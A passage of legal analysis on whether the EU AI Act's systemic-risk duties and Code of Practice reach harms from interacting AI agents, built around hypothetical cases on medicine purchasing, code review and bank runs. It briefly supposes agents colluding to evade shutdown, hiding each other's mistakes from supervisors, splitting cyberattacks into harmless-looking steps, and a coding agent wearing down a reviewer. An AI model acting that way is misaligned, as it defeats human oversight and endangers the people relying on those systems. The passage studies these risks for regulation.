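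Interaction risks can also grow after a model's release, even if the model doesn't change. Suppose twenty hospitals used purchasing agents when the provider wrote its Model Report, and several hundred use them a year later. Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include near misses and material changes in the model's use or in the products that contain it. A run on a drug that ended before anyone went without treatment would be a near miss. The provider would then have to repeat the full assessment.

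When a provider deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. But when customers change how they use the model, the provider only has to finish within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of it, so the purchasing agents could spread well before anyone reassesses them. The Model Report partly remedies this, because it must state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the provider's reasoning would no longer hold. A provider could write that its conclusion assumes fewer than fifty hospitals use the agents, which would make their spread much harder to overlook.

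### How the Code's recitals affect the reading

At several of these steps, the outcome depends on how broadly a signatory reads phrases such as "expected use context". The recitals mostly favour a broad reading. Recital (b), on considering the systems and software around a model, makes it hard to argue that other agents are irrelevant simply because they are outside the model.

In recital (g) of the text by Samwald and colleagues, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. They also accept that they should project current rates of adoption and research into the future when identifying risks. So if few hospitals use purchasing agents today but the number is doubling every few months, a provider should consider the number it can expect as well as the current one when deciding whether there are enough to matter.

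Recital (i) calls for purposive interpretation, which means reading each commitment in light of its aim, here assessing and mitigating systemic risks. If other agents' behaviour makes a use dangerous, testing the model without those agents defeats that aim. But the same recital refers doubts about Appendix 1 back to the Act's definition of systemic risk, so a signatory cannot use the recital to avoid the word "specific" in that definition. Recital (c) also calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, so a provider with no sign that its model is spreading in any one market could reasonably do less.

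In their statement on the final chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted it urged the European Commission to clarify that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They also asked the AI Office for continuing guidance on compliance as the technology develops. Recital (i) requires signatories to read the chapter in accordance with such guidance, so it could settle whether the obligations cover interaction risks.

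Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. Christoph Winter, who edits a Cambridge commentary on these rules, writes in a post by the Institute for Law & AI that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. This flexibility makes the case for coverage plausible but doesn't prove it, because the same category could also be read to exclude interacting agents.

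### Support from The Future Society and the Commission

*Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, gives an early interpretation of how Chapter V applies to agents. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on a draft of the report, Staes-Polet argued that the chapter requires model providers to consider what others build on their models as well as the agents they build themselves. His example was AutoGPT, an agent that outside developers made using OpenAI's models.

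Staes-Polet also described a division of labour in which model providers would map the broad pathways to harm, system providers would work out more specific scenarios, and deployers would have a simpler task, closer to filling in a form. He placed particular responsibility on model providers because of their resources and technical expertise. In Case 1, the model provider would describe how large numbers of purchasing agents could worsen a shortage, and the firms that built those agents would add how often the agents reorder and what data they use.

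Staes-Polet's comments support one step in the argument, that a model provider's duties extend to its customers' agents, but do not show that those duties cover what the agents do to one another. The comments were about agents in general, came months before the Code was final, and did not address harms that arise only when several agents are involved.

The closest thing to an official view is the European Commission help desk's answer on agents. The Commission writes that the obligations for models with systemic risk "include considerations regarding the model's autonomous capabilities and its agentic use". As examples of how the Code puts this into practice, the Commission cites the entry on interactions with other AI, the mitigation on safe ecosystems of agents and the requirement to test a model in its expected use context. It also cites the entries on autonomy, long-term planning, access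 to tools and human oversight.

So the Commission, which supervises these providers, treats the entry on interactions as part of how the legal obligations work. Otherwise, a provider might dismiss the entry as one line in a long appendix. The Commission does not cite the entries on collusion and miscoordination, but it was only giving examples, so the omission means little. The larger weakness is that the word "considerations" is vague. A provider could consider interactions, find nothing alarming and stop. The Commission's preliminary position may also change, since the AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

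### The objection that a source is only something to consider

The main objection is that the Code mentions interactions but doesn't require anyone to do much about them. Gardhouse and Oueslati write in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the Code acknowledges risks that emerge only from interactions between agents. But they find no guidance in it on how to mitigate these risks or whether model providers are responsible for them. Oueslati makes this criticism despite having co-written *Ahead of the Curve*, which interprets Chapter V as reaching far downstream.

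The Code's structure supports the objection, because the Code lists interaction only as a source of risk and gives techniques for safe ecosystems of agents only as an example of a mitigation.

In a policy brief for Mila, Nugteren interprets the same passages more strongly. She reads the Code as requiring providers to evaluate collusion and miscoordination and to adopt mitigations for safe ecosystems of agents. This overstates what the Code requires. A signatory must evaluate a propensity to collude only when it is relevant to a systemic risk the signatory has identified, and the signatory may use another effective mitigation instead of the ecosystem techniques.

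The objection's point about mitigations is easier to answer. The safety mitigations in Measure 5.1, such as filtering a model's outputs and training it to refuse dangerous requests, are all examples. A signatory can choose how to mitigate the risk of a large cyberattack, but it still has to make that risk acceptable. The same is true of a shortage that interacting agents cause, if the signatory has identified it as a systemic risk.

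The part about sources is harder to answer. Once a signatory has connected a source to a systemic risk, it has to model how the harm could come about, and it cannot do this properly while leaving out the main cause. But the Code does not require signatories to assess any source for its own sake. Even a model's offensive cyber capabilities are only a source. Providers have to test those capabilities anyway because they lead directly to cyber offence, one of the four specified risks, but none of the four is specific to interaction.

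The case for coverage is strongest where interaction can contribute to the four specified risks. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Agents could cause this together, even if none could alone, by warning one another of an approaching shutdown or hiding one another's mistakes from a human supervisor. They could also divide a cyberattack into steps that each look harmless. Every signatory must assess loss of control and cyber offence, and does not first have to decide whether they are systemic. If collusion could plausibly lead to either, an assessment that ignored it would be inadequate.

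Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess the sources of systemic risks, and the Code's safety margin has to allow for uncertainty about them. These requirements limit what a provider could gain from a technical objection based on Appendix 1.3. The Appendix presents its list of sources as an aid to identifying risks, and signatories identify the four specified risks automatically, so a provider might claim that it never has to consult the list for those four.

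The reply only partly works for Case 1. If the provider lists a medicine shortage as a risk and finds it systemic, then at every later stage it has to deal with the interaction between purchasing agents. If the provider never thinks of the shortage, few of those duties take effect. The AI Office could challenge the omission, but it would have to argue that the provider should have foreseen the shortage, because the provider would not have skipped any mandatory item.

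In Case 2, each provider should consider how its own model behaves with other AI. One might ask whether its coding agent becomes more persuasive after repeated rejections, and the other whether its reviewing agent becomes easier to persuade. The Code encourages cooperation and the sharing of evaluation methods, but it does not require the two companies to test their models together, so each could carry out a reasonable assessment and still miss the flaw.

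Case 3 remains outside the obligations on even the most generous reading, because none of its agents runs on a systemic-risk model.

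## The case that the legal definition leaves them out

The case for coverage depends on at least some interaction risks being systemic in the Act's sense, which opponents deny. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. A signatory that finds one of these elements missing can leave the risk out of its assessment, however serious the harm would be, unless the risk is one of the four specified ones.

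### Specific to high-impact capabilities

Agents can cause harm together without the capabilities of a frontier model. In Case 1, hospitals' purchasing agents cause a shortage of an antibiotic that was already scarce. A script of a few lines could cause the same shortage if enough hospitals used it to order more whenever the wholesaler's stock fell. If simple software creates a risk as easily as a frontier model does, it is hard to call the risk specific to frontier capabilities.

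Miscoordination fits this element worst. Hammond and colleagues expect the problem to ease as models get better at predicting one another, so it may be more typical of weaker models than of the most advanced ones.

Whether the definition leaves these risks out depends on what "specific" means. If it means that a risk can arise only through high-impact capabilities, almost nothing qualifies. People carried out cyberattacks and chemical attacks long before general-purpose models existed, yet every signatory to the Code must assess both risks. In the Code, Samwald and colleagues describe these risks in comparative terms, as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers or significantly increasing the damage they can do. Recital 110 of the Act similarly refers to "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered", as quoted in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model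 with Systemic Risk* (2026). On this comparative reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if they make it significantly more likely or more severe.

Case 2 fits the legal definition well under the comparative reading. The reviewing agent lets a security flaw through because the coding agent keeps improving its explanations, and a weaker model would probably have failed to persuade the reviewing agent.

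Case 1 is more doubtful. The ordering behaviour is simple, but hospitals hand purchasing over to agents only because the model can deal with suppliers and contracts without supervision. Opponents can answer that this ability explains the model's popularity rather than the shortage, and that the definition deals with popularity separately, under "reach". That objection is partly persuasive. The responsible provider would be easy to identify, but it is harder to show that the risk is specific to what that provider's model can do.

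### How officials and scholars interpret "specific"

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Taken literally, this would exclude any harm that older or smaller models can cause equally well. But the phrase comes from an introductory summary. The guidelines then explain which models belong in the regulated class, but say little about which risks their providers must assess.

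In a later passage, the Commission accepts that a provider can show that its model presents no systemic risks by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. The Commission therefore treats high-impact capabilities as a necessary condition for systemic risk, but it does not say how closely a particular risk must depend on them.

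The Commission also says that "high-impact" is not a fixed level, and it expects the threshold to rise as models improve. Carey calls the definition recursive for this reason. The skills that let an agent run a hospital's purchasing today may be ordinary in a few years. On a strict reading, the risk from interactions between such agents would then drop out of the definition just as many more hospitals adopted them. This counts against the strict reading, although a defender could say that ordinary product rules should cover ordinary risks.

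The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter favoured a narrow interpretation. Their statement, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, called specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They asked the Commission to confirm this, which suggests that the point was unsettled. The guidelines that followed eight days later did not settle it and did not discuss interacting agents.

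Academic work supports both sides. Gardhouse and colleagues paraphrase the definition as covering risks "stemming from those capabilities", which is a looser link than "specific to". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. That reading helps opponents, because even a frontier model's provider can insist that all three elements of the definition be met.

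Neither the EU's Court of Justice nor the AI Office appears to have published a decision on what "specific" requires. Only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission gained the power to impose fines only in August 2026, so a test case may take years. The Institute for Law & AI describes the Cambridge commentary, launched in April 2026, as the first scholarly commentary devoted to these provisions.

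### Significant impact on the Union market

The second element is easier to satisfy. A shortage of antibiotics in several countries would qualify, as would a serious flaw in software that banks and hospitals depend on. But many harms from interacting agents would not qualify. For example, if AI assistants booked every restaurant table in a town, it would be a nuisance but would not affect the Union market.

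Opponents can still argue that a harm is not reasonably foreseeable, because most of the evidence comes from simulations and a provider may know little about the agents its model will meet. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, answers that this argument weakens as companies routinely deploy agents together. She notes that shared technical standards, such as Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, already help AI systems from different providers work together. Her argument concerns providers of high-risk systems, but it applies here because they too must deal with "reasonably foreseeable" risks. A company that publishes a protocol for connecting agents can hardly claim it did not expect them to interact.

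A large impact does not make up for a weak link to capabilities. According to an abstract in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Theodoros Karathanasis, a research fellow there, finds that the terms "high-impact" and "significant impact" make it easy to confuse the source of a risk with the extent of its effects. Supporters of coverage sometimes make this mistake. The number of patients who go without antibiotics in Case 1 shows that the impact is significant, but not whether frontier capabilities caused the shortage.

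### Propagation at scale across the value chain

When thousands of products inherit a flaw in a model, the flaw spreads down the value chain from developer to users. Harm from interacting agents often spreads from one company's agent to another's instead. Opponents can argue that lawmakers had only spread down the value chain in mind.

Case 1 meets the element even on this narrow view, because hundreds of purchasing agents inherit the same tendency from one model. In Case 2, the flaw arises where two value chains meet and then spreads through the software the agents produced. The banks and hospitals that install the software may never have used either model, so a strict reader could say the harm falls outside both chains.

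The Act doesn't define "value chain", which leaves room for a broader reading. Carey takes the phrase to mean the whole AI ecosystem, so it wouldn't matter which company's agent passes the harm on. The Code also requires only that the impact "can be propagated" across the chain, so the harm need not start at the top and travel down. The value-chain element seems unlikely to exclude a large interaction risk on its own, since a provider would have to explain why the route by which a harm reached thousands of organisations should exclude it.

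### Risks "stemming from the model"

Signatories commit to identifying "the systemic risks stemming from the model". The word "model" is singular, whereas an interaction risk needs at least two agents. In Case 2, each provider could say that the risk stems from the pairing and not from its own model.

This argument would also exclude risks that the Code covers. A chemical attack needs more than a model, including someone willing to carry it out, but the Code still treats it as a risk stemming from the model. The Code's definition of a source also allows for combinations of factors, so a model can be one cause among several.

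It is harder to say how large the model's contribution must be. Each model in Case 2 is indispensable. But suppose a frontier model ran only one in a hundred of the purchasing agents in Case 1 and simpler software ran the rest. The shortage would have happened anyway, and the model's provider could reasonably deny that the risk stemmed from its model.

A related argument is that only systems interact. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes recital 97 of the Act, under which models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model with no tools cannot order antibiotics or approve code. Interaction therefore seems to be the responsibility of those who build and run systems, and the Code's safety chapter is not addressed to them. Carey calls this division a regulatory blind spot. He argues that lawmakers defined systemic risk at the level of the model, while the systems in which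 the risk materialises may escape meaningful oversight unless they count as high-risk.

But a model with no tools cannot carry out a cyberattack either, yet signatories must assess that risk. The Code's recitals also say they should consider the software around a model. The argument is more convincing when a customer has added the dangerous behaviour. If the software firms in Case 1 had written the rule to reorder whenever stock falls, and the model only carried it out, the risk would come mainly from the firms' systems.

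### The specified risks and the capability tiers

None of the four risks that every signatory to the Code must assess is an interaction risk. The drafters chose those four with recital 110 and international approaches in mind. They listed interaction as a source of systemic risk, so its absence from the four is weak evidence that they did not consider it a systemic risk in its own right. It is weak because the Code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks.

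The Code defines loss of control in terms of control over "a model", which counts against supporters who may try to fit interaction risks into that category. In Case 1, the hospitals lose control of the market for a drug, but each keeps control of its own purchasing agent and could switch it off at any moment.

Opponents have a stronger argument in Measure 4.1, which covers deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Its capability tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. A signatory must also estimate when one of its future models will exceed the highest tier its models have already reached. These requirements work for a risk that increases when a company trains a more capable model, but not for one that increases because more customers use the same model, as in Case 1.

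The exception that allows other criteria does not extend to the four specified risks. For example, if agents could escape human control by covering for one another, the signatory would have to assess that danger with capability tiers. The signatory could include the model's tendency to collude in those tiers, since the Code allows them to incorporate propensities and risk estimates. So Measure 4.1 makes interaction awkward to assess but does not exclude it. The exception also suggests that the drafters expected some systemic risks not to depend mainly on capabilities.

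The Code makes a similar assumption about models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. A signatory can skip independent external evaluation of such a model if, among other conditions, the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. Those scores would not show that a less capable but cheaper model was about to take over purchasing in hundreds of hospitals. However, the signatory must also foresee no materially different risk scenario, so it could not use the exemption if it knew about the hospitals' plans.

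### Case 3 and the Flash Crash

In Case 3, thousands of businesses use agents that move spare cash between banks, and the agents set off a run on one bank and then another. The closest precedent is the Flash Crash of 2010. Nugteren, citing the report by American financial regulators, writes that a single sell order triggered mutually reinforcing reactions among trading algorithms. These reactions temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, although no individual system malfunctioned.

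The agents in Case 3 also work as intended. An agent that withdraws its customer's money from a bank with unusual outflows is protecting that customer. When many agents follow the same rule, each withdrawal adds to the outflows and gives other agents a reason to withdraw. An inspector who examined the agents one by one might find no fault in any of them.

The Flash Crash shows that a cascade of this kind can be large enough to have a significant impact on the market. But if trading programs could cause one in 2010, more than a decade before ChatGPT, the risk does not depend on the capabilities of today's most advanced models. The comparative reading doesn't help either, because Case 3 involves no frontier model that could make the run worse. The risk therefore fails the first element of the definition.

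Carey explains that the AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from finance. In finance, the term refers to failures that spread through the connections between institutions, such as a run that spreads from bank to bank. Carey quotes the definition in EU law on financial supervision, "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The AI Act's concept also covers harm that a model causes in society at large, but it ties the risk to capabilities. The withdrawals in Case 3 would therefore probably count as a systemic risk under the financial definition but not under the AI Act's.

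### Who would owe a duty in Case 3

Even if the risk met the definition, nobody in Case 3 would have to assess it under Chapter V, because Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk and Case 3 has no such providers.

The companies that developed the small models might have lighter duties. The European Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Providers of such models have documentation and copyright duties, with some exemptions for open-source releases, but do not have to assess large-scale harms. Providers usually have no duties under Chapter V for models trained with less computing power, or for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as moving cash between accounts.

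Chapter V places no duties on the software firms that supply the agents or the businesses that use them, unless a software firm modifies a model so heavily that it becomes a model provider itself. Nugteren describes the general problem as "collective risks that no individual provider is obligated to assess or mitigate". She adds that some of these risks do not belong under the AI Act, which is a reasonable view of bank runs.

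A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations still belongs in the regulated class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But its provider does not have to notify the Commission, because only the computing thresholds currently trigger that duty. The models in Case 3 would not be classified on this basis because they are not especially capable.

### How far recital 110 closes the gap

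Recital 110 is the best textual support for a broader definition. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a literature review, quotes its opening, which shows that the recital's list of examples is not exhaustive. According to the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and its autonomy and access to tools also matter. If reach can increase a systemic risk, "specific to high-impact capabilities" cannot mean that capabilities must be the only cause. This strengthens the argument that the definition covers Case 1, where the model's spread through hospitals is much of the problem.

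Besides chain reactions, the recital mentions "the effects of interaction and tool use". That phrase supports coverage less than it seems to, because the recital's examples are the ability to control physical systems and to interfere with critical infrastructure. Lawmakers were apparently thinking of how a model acts on the world, and may not have considered agents that act on one another. The mention of chain reactions supports coverage better, since the recital does not limit how many systems may take part in one.

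A recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot remove the article's conditions. Recital 110 makes the strict reading of "specific" less plausible, which strengthens Case 2 and keeps Case 1 arguable. It does not help Case 3, because it describes risks that general-purpose models pose and places no duty on anyone whose model is outside the class.

### How far designation closes the gap

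The Commission could bring smaller models into the systemic-risk class by designating them, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model qualifies if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII. These criteria include the model's autonomy, its access to tools and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Carey notes that the Act does not explain how to weigh the criteria against one another, so the Commission has considerable freedom.

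In Case 3, this power would help only in some circumstances. The Commission designates models one at a time, based on each model's own capabilities or impact, so it cannot designate a group of models for being dangerous together. If dozens of software firms each use a different small model, each model may have far fewer than 10,000 business users. If most of the firms build on the same popular model, the Commission could designate that model, provided it is general-purpose. Its provider would have to comply with Article 55 once the Commission informed it of the decision, and could not ask for a reassessment for at least six months.

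The provider could then turn to the definition again, accepting that its model has an "equivalent" impact but arguing that a run on a bank is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because its model has none. The Act has no clear answer to this. If the provider were right, designating a model for its impact alone could leave the provider with nothing to assess, which lawmakers presumably did not intend. This is a good reason to interpret "specific" loosely, at least for designated models. But the definition refers to the capabilities of general-purpose models as a group, so the provider might instead have to assess only the risks typical of frontier models.

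The Commission can also change the computing threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Lowering the threshold would bring in more of the models behind everyday agents, but also many models that pose no unusual risk. Carey counts around 25 models above 10^25 operations in 2025, and reports 63 at the 10^24 level in December 2024. If the Commission instead narrows the class, as the Code's chairs want, designation will be the only way to bring most of the models behind everyday agents back in.

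## The case for relying on other rules

Article 55 applies to a small group of companies, which often know little about how their customers' agents operate. The alternative is to regulate interacting agents where people use them, through the Act's rules for high-risk systems and through laws on particular harms or industries. Nugteren thinks some interaction risks do not belong under the AI Act. She would leave cartel-like collusion to competition law, and other risks to the regulation of energy, healthcare or financial services. But she also wants providers of general-purpose models to test for interactions they can foresee, so she does not treat other laws as a full substitute.

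The practical argument for this view is that the companies closest to an agent know most about its use. In Case 1, they know how often the purchasing agents reorder and how much they may spend. Nugteren would therefore give system providers and deployers the main responsibility for testing agents in their own environments. Model providers would document what they know about how a model interacts, and state where they have not tested it with other agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, similarly argue that an agent's legal duties depend more on its field, its actions and the people it affects than on its internal design, because most agents share the same design.

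The high-risk rules are also legally attractive because they protect health, safety and fundamental rights even against risks that are not specific to high-impact capabilities. An agent built on a small model can therefore be high-risk as easily as one built on a frontier model.

However, other laws do not narrow Article 55, since signatories to the Code must assess the risk of cyberattacks even though these are already crimes. The case for relying on other rules is therefore mainly about which rules would work best.

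### What the high-risk rules require

If the purchasing agents in Case 1 were high-risk systems, Article 9 would require the software firm that provides them to identify, analyse and reduce their reasonably foreseeable risks. A firm that sells the same agent to hundreds of hospitals could hardly claim not to have foreseen those agents competing for the same stock. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft European standard for Article 9 also requires a provider to consider how autonomous and adaptive its system is.

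Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from "interaction with natural persons or other systems". Gardhouse and colleagues think this robustness requirement suits agents better than the Act's accuracy requirement, which assumes that a task has a correct answer. A hospital in a shortage, for example, has no single correct order to place. But robustness does not fit Case 1 well either, because none of the purchasing agents makes an error.

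Article 72(2) is more direct. It requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor the systems' performance once they are on the market and, where relevant, to analyse their interaction with other AI systems. Article 55 does not mention such interaction, so a supporter of this view could argue that lawmakers considered it and assigned it to the providers of systems. This supports the view only modestly, because Article 55 covers the sources of systemic risks without listing any.

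Deployers also have duties under Article 26, which requires them to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system for risks. In Case 1, the hospitals and pharmacy chains are the deployers, and they could not avoid this role by leaving the technical work to the software firm. The Commission explains, in guidelines quoted in Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), that a deployer takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, which "does not necessarily require technical control".

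A hospital may find these duties hard to carry out. Nugteren notes that deployers have no standard way to specify, before they buy an agent, how it should behave alongside other automated systems, or to check its behaviour afterwards. If the provider has not documented how the agent interacts with others, the instructions the hospital must follow will not help.

The monitoring duty has a similar weakness, because each provider analyses only its own system's interactions. If twenty software firms supplied the purchasing agents in Case 1, each might see only that its own system was busier than usual that afternoon. As Nugteren points out, the Act gives these firms no mechanism for sharing what they find.

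### When several agents count as one system

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would prevent companies from avoiding the high-risk rules by dividing a sensitive task among several agents, none of which looks high-risk alone. Where several AI systems together materially influence an individual decision, the Commission would treat them as one system. The draft expressly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

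Suppose a bank uses one agent to collect a loan applicant's records, another to calculate a credit score and a third to recommend a decision. Scoring a person's credit is a high-risk use, so the three agents would form a single high-risk system. The exemption for preparatory tasks would not cover the agent that collects the records, because its output is used in the decision. An agent that only books the applicant's appointment could remain outside the high-risk system. Having an employee approve each recommendation would not be enough to exempt the system.

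This approach makes some interaction risks easier to regulate. If the scoring agent misreads the first agent's summaries, the fault is inside one system, and that system's provider must deal with it under Article 9. Nobody has to argue whether another company's agent was a foreseeable part of the environment.

This approach depends on the agents sharing a high-risk purpose, though. The agents in Case 1 buy medicines for separate and sometimes competing customers, so they do not form one system. Nugteren likewise criticizes the draft for covering agents that jointly serve one high-risk purpose but not the collective risks of agents under separate control. Case 2 comes closer to meeting the condition, because one company has connected a coding agent and a reviewing agent to produce software, but producing software is not in itself a listed high-risk use.

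The draft dates from 19 May 2026 and apparently remains a draft. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. On 12 November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still referred to the text as draft guidance. Even the final guidelines will not be binding.

### Agents outside the high-risk list

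Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which a system's intended use can make it high-risk. Only certain uses within each area count, and the European Commission describes the list of uses as exhaustive.

Buying medicines does not appear to be one of the high-risk uses. The critical infrastructure uses concern digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The essential services uses include decisions on public benefits, credit scores, the pricing of life and health insurance, and the handling of emergency calls. A purchasing agent could therefore contribute to an EU-wide shortage of antibiotics without being a high-risk system.

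The agent's marketing could change this result, because the draft guidelines make it harder for general-use systems to avoid high-risk classification. A general office agent might count as high-risk because a hospital could use it to screen job applicants. Its provider would then arguably also have to consider the risks of its purchasing work. A specialist purchasing agent would not count as high-risk, although it would carry the same risk of worsening a shortage.

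Many other everyday agents are outside the list. Nannini and colleagues survey common types of agent and classify recruitment agents as high-risk, but not coding or sales agents. They classify a customer-service agent as high-risk only if it contributes to decisions on matters such as credit or insurance. An accounting agent is high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness, but the Commission's draft excludes systems that assess only companies.

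Nugteren expects narrow agents of this kind to meet other agents routinely in consumer apps, online services and business software. This seriously weakens the case for relying on the high-risk rules, because Article 72(2), which has the Act's clearest duty to examine interaction, does not apply to many of the agents that will interact most.

### What the transparency rules add

Article 50 applies to agents whether or not they are high-risk. Among other things, it requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The Commission published draft guidelines on the article on 8 May 2026. According to Nugteren, they confirm that agents are within scope and that an interaction can consist of actions as well as words. If a provider cannot reliably tell whether its agent will interact with a person, the agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever such an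 interaction is likely.

Unlike the guidelines on high-risk classification, these have a final text. The European Commission approved the content in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, but postponed formal adoption until all translations were ready. The guidelines appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November, according to Jones Walker. The duties themselves have applied since 2 August.

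The final guidelines seem mostly to clarify the draft. TrustArc, a compliance company, describes them as largely consistent with the draft, with new worked examples and an explanation of how Article 50 relates to the Act's rules on prohibited practices and AI literacy. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) adds that the Commission clarified which companies the duties cover, with specific wording on agents.

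The duty to inform people still does little about interaction risks. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists agents among the systems covered, but the duty applies only when a system interacts directly with a person, so it does not cover two agents that deal only with each other. In Case 1, a wholesaler's employee might learn that an AI agent had placed an order, but not that hundreds of other agents were reacting to the same stock levels.

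Nugteren recommends requiring providers to disclose when several agents have contributed to an output. This would help a person who sees one interface and does not know that other agents shaped the answer, but it would not help a patient whose pharmacy has run out of antibiotics.

### The delay until 2027 and 2028

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028 partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

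The new dates do not depend on when those standards are ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies not to plan on another extension.

The transitional rule may matter for longer than the delay does. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 regardless. The assessment is made by type and model, which suggests later copies of an unchanged agent could also be exempt.

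This rule is a poor fit for interaction risks, which can grow while an agent's design stays the same. A recruitment agent sold in early 2027 might deal mostly with human applicants. By 2029, most applicants might use their own agents, which adapt to the recruitment agent's preferences and to one another. The provider could still say that the recruitment agent's design had not changed.

The Act is also hard to apply to agents that learn from use. Nugteren points out that it treats a "substantial modification" as a distinct event, whereas such an agent may adapt a little with every task. She asks for guidance on when this learning requires a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues go further, concluding that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If they are right, the rules would keep some agents off the market. This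 would prevent certain interaction risks but also mean a serious loss of useful products.

### Proposals to classify agents by autonomy

Some researchers would extend the high-risk class to more agents. Oueslati and Staes-Polet argue in *Ahead of the Curve* that autonomous action, tool use and coordination between agents may justify updating Annex III. Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo propose a "Risk Jump" in *Agentic AI* (2025). As Nugteren describes it, a highly autonomous system would automatically become high-risk, even if Annex III doesn't list its field.

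This rule would probably cover the purchasing agents in Case 1, because they order medicines without supervision. Their providers would have to assess foreseeable risks and analyse interaction with other agents, whatever model the agents used. A company's description of its product would also matter less under this rule.

The main objection is that autonomy comes in degrees. Some agents ask for approval before each action, while others carry out long plans alone. Nugteren would consider two features together instead of relying on a single test of autonomy. The first is whether an agent acts only when someone prompts it or can start a task long after the original instruction. The second is how sensitive its tools are, since an agent that can only search the web is very different from one that can move money.

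The objection does not defeat the proposal, because lawmakers often draw a line on a continuous scale, as they did with the threshold of 10^25 operations. But a company could easily get around a line based on autonomy by adding an approval button that busy employees press without reading, and then describing its agent as supervised.

Autonomy is also an imperfect guide to interaction risk. The pricing software at German petrol stations did one narrow job, yet it appears to have kept prices high. An agent that analyses data alone for a week may be far more autonomous but pose no interaction risk. A better test would also consider how often an agent deals with agents outside its deployer's control, and how much harm could follow.

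The limits on the Commission's legal powers are another obstacle. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses through a delegated act, but Article 7(1) requires new uses to fall within the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. Nugteren sees this power as a possible route to an autonomy threshold. The Commission might be able to add agents that balance supply and demand on an electricity grid, but a rule for all highly autonomous agents, whatever their field, would probably require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

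### Competition law and sector regulation

EU competition law prohibits companies from coordinating their prices and from abusing a dominant position, whatever technology they use. If two retailers' agents exchanged plans to raise prices, the retailers could not expect to avoid liability by blaming the software. The law is much less certain when agents learn to keep prices high just by observing one another, because a company may lawfully adapt to its rivals' prices on its own. The German petrol stations may be an example. Competition law also does little about agents that cause harm without restricting competition, such as the purchasing agents that worsen a shortage in Case 1 or the reviewing agent that approves a security flaw in Case 2.

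Sector regulation can address risks from interacting agents without requiring anyone to predict how particular agents will behave. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, trading venues must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. A halt can interrupt a cascade like the Flash Crash regardless of which programs caused it. Banking supervisors also have experience with runs such as the one in Case 3. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, will also oversee AI systems used in regulated financial services, according to Legal 500, so one authority will know both the market and the agents.

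Case 2 might fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for software and connected devices. Nannini and colleagues list it among the laws that can apply when a coding agent's work goes into such products. The software company would be responsible for its product's security whether a person or an agent wrote the code, and it could not excuse the flaw on the grounds that both agents had passed their providers' tests. However, most of the law's requirements do not apply until December 2027, and they give the two model providers no reason to examine how their models affect each other.

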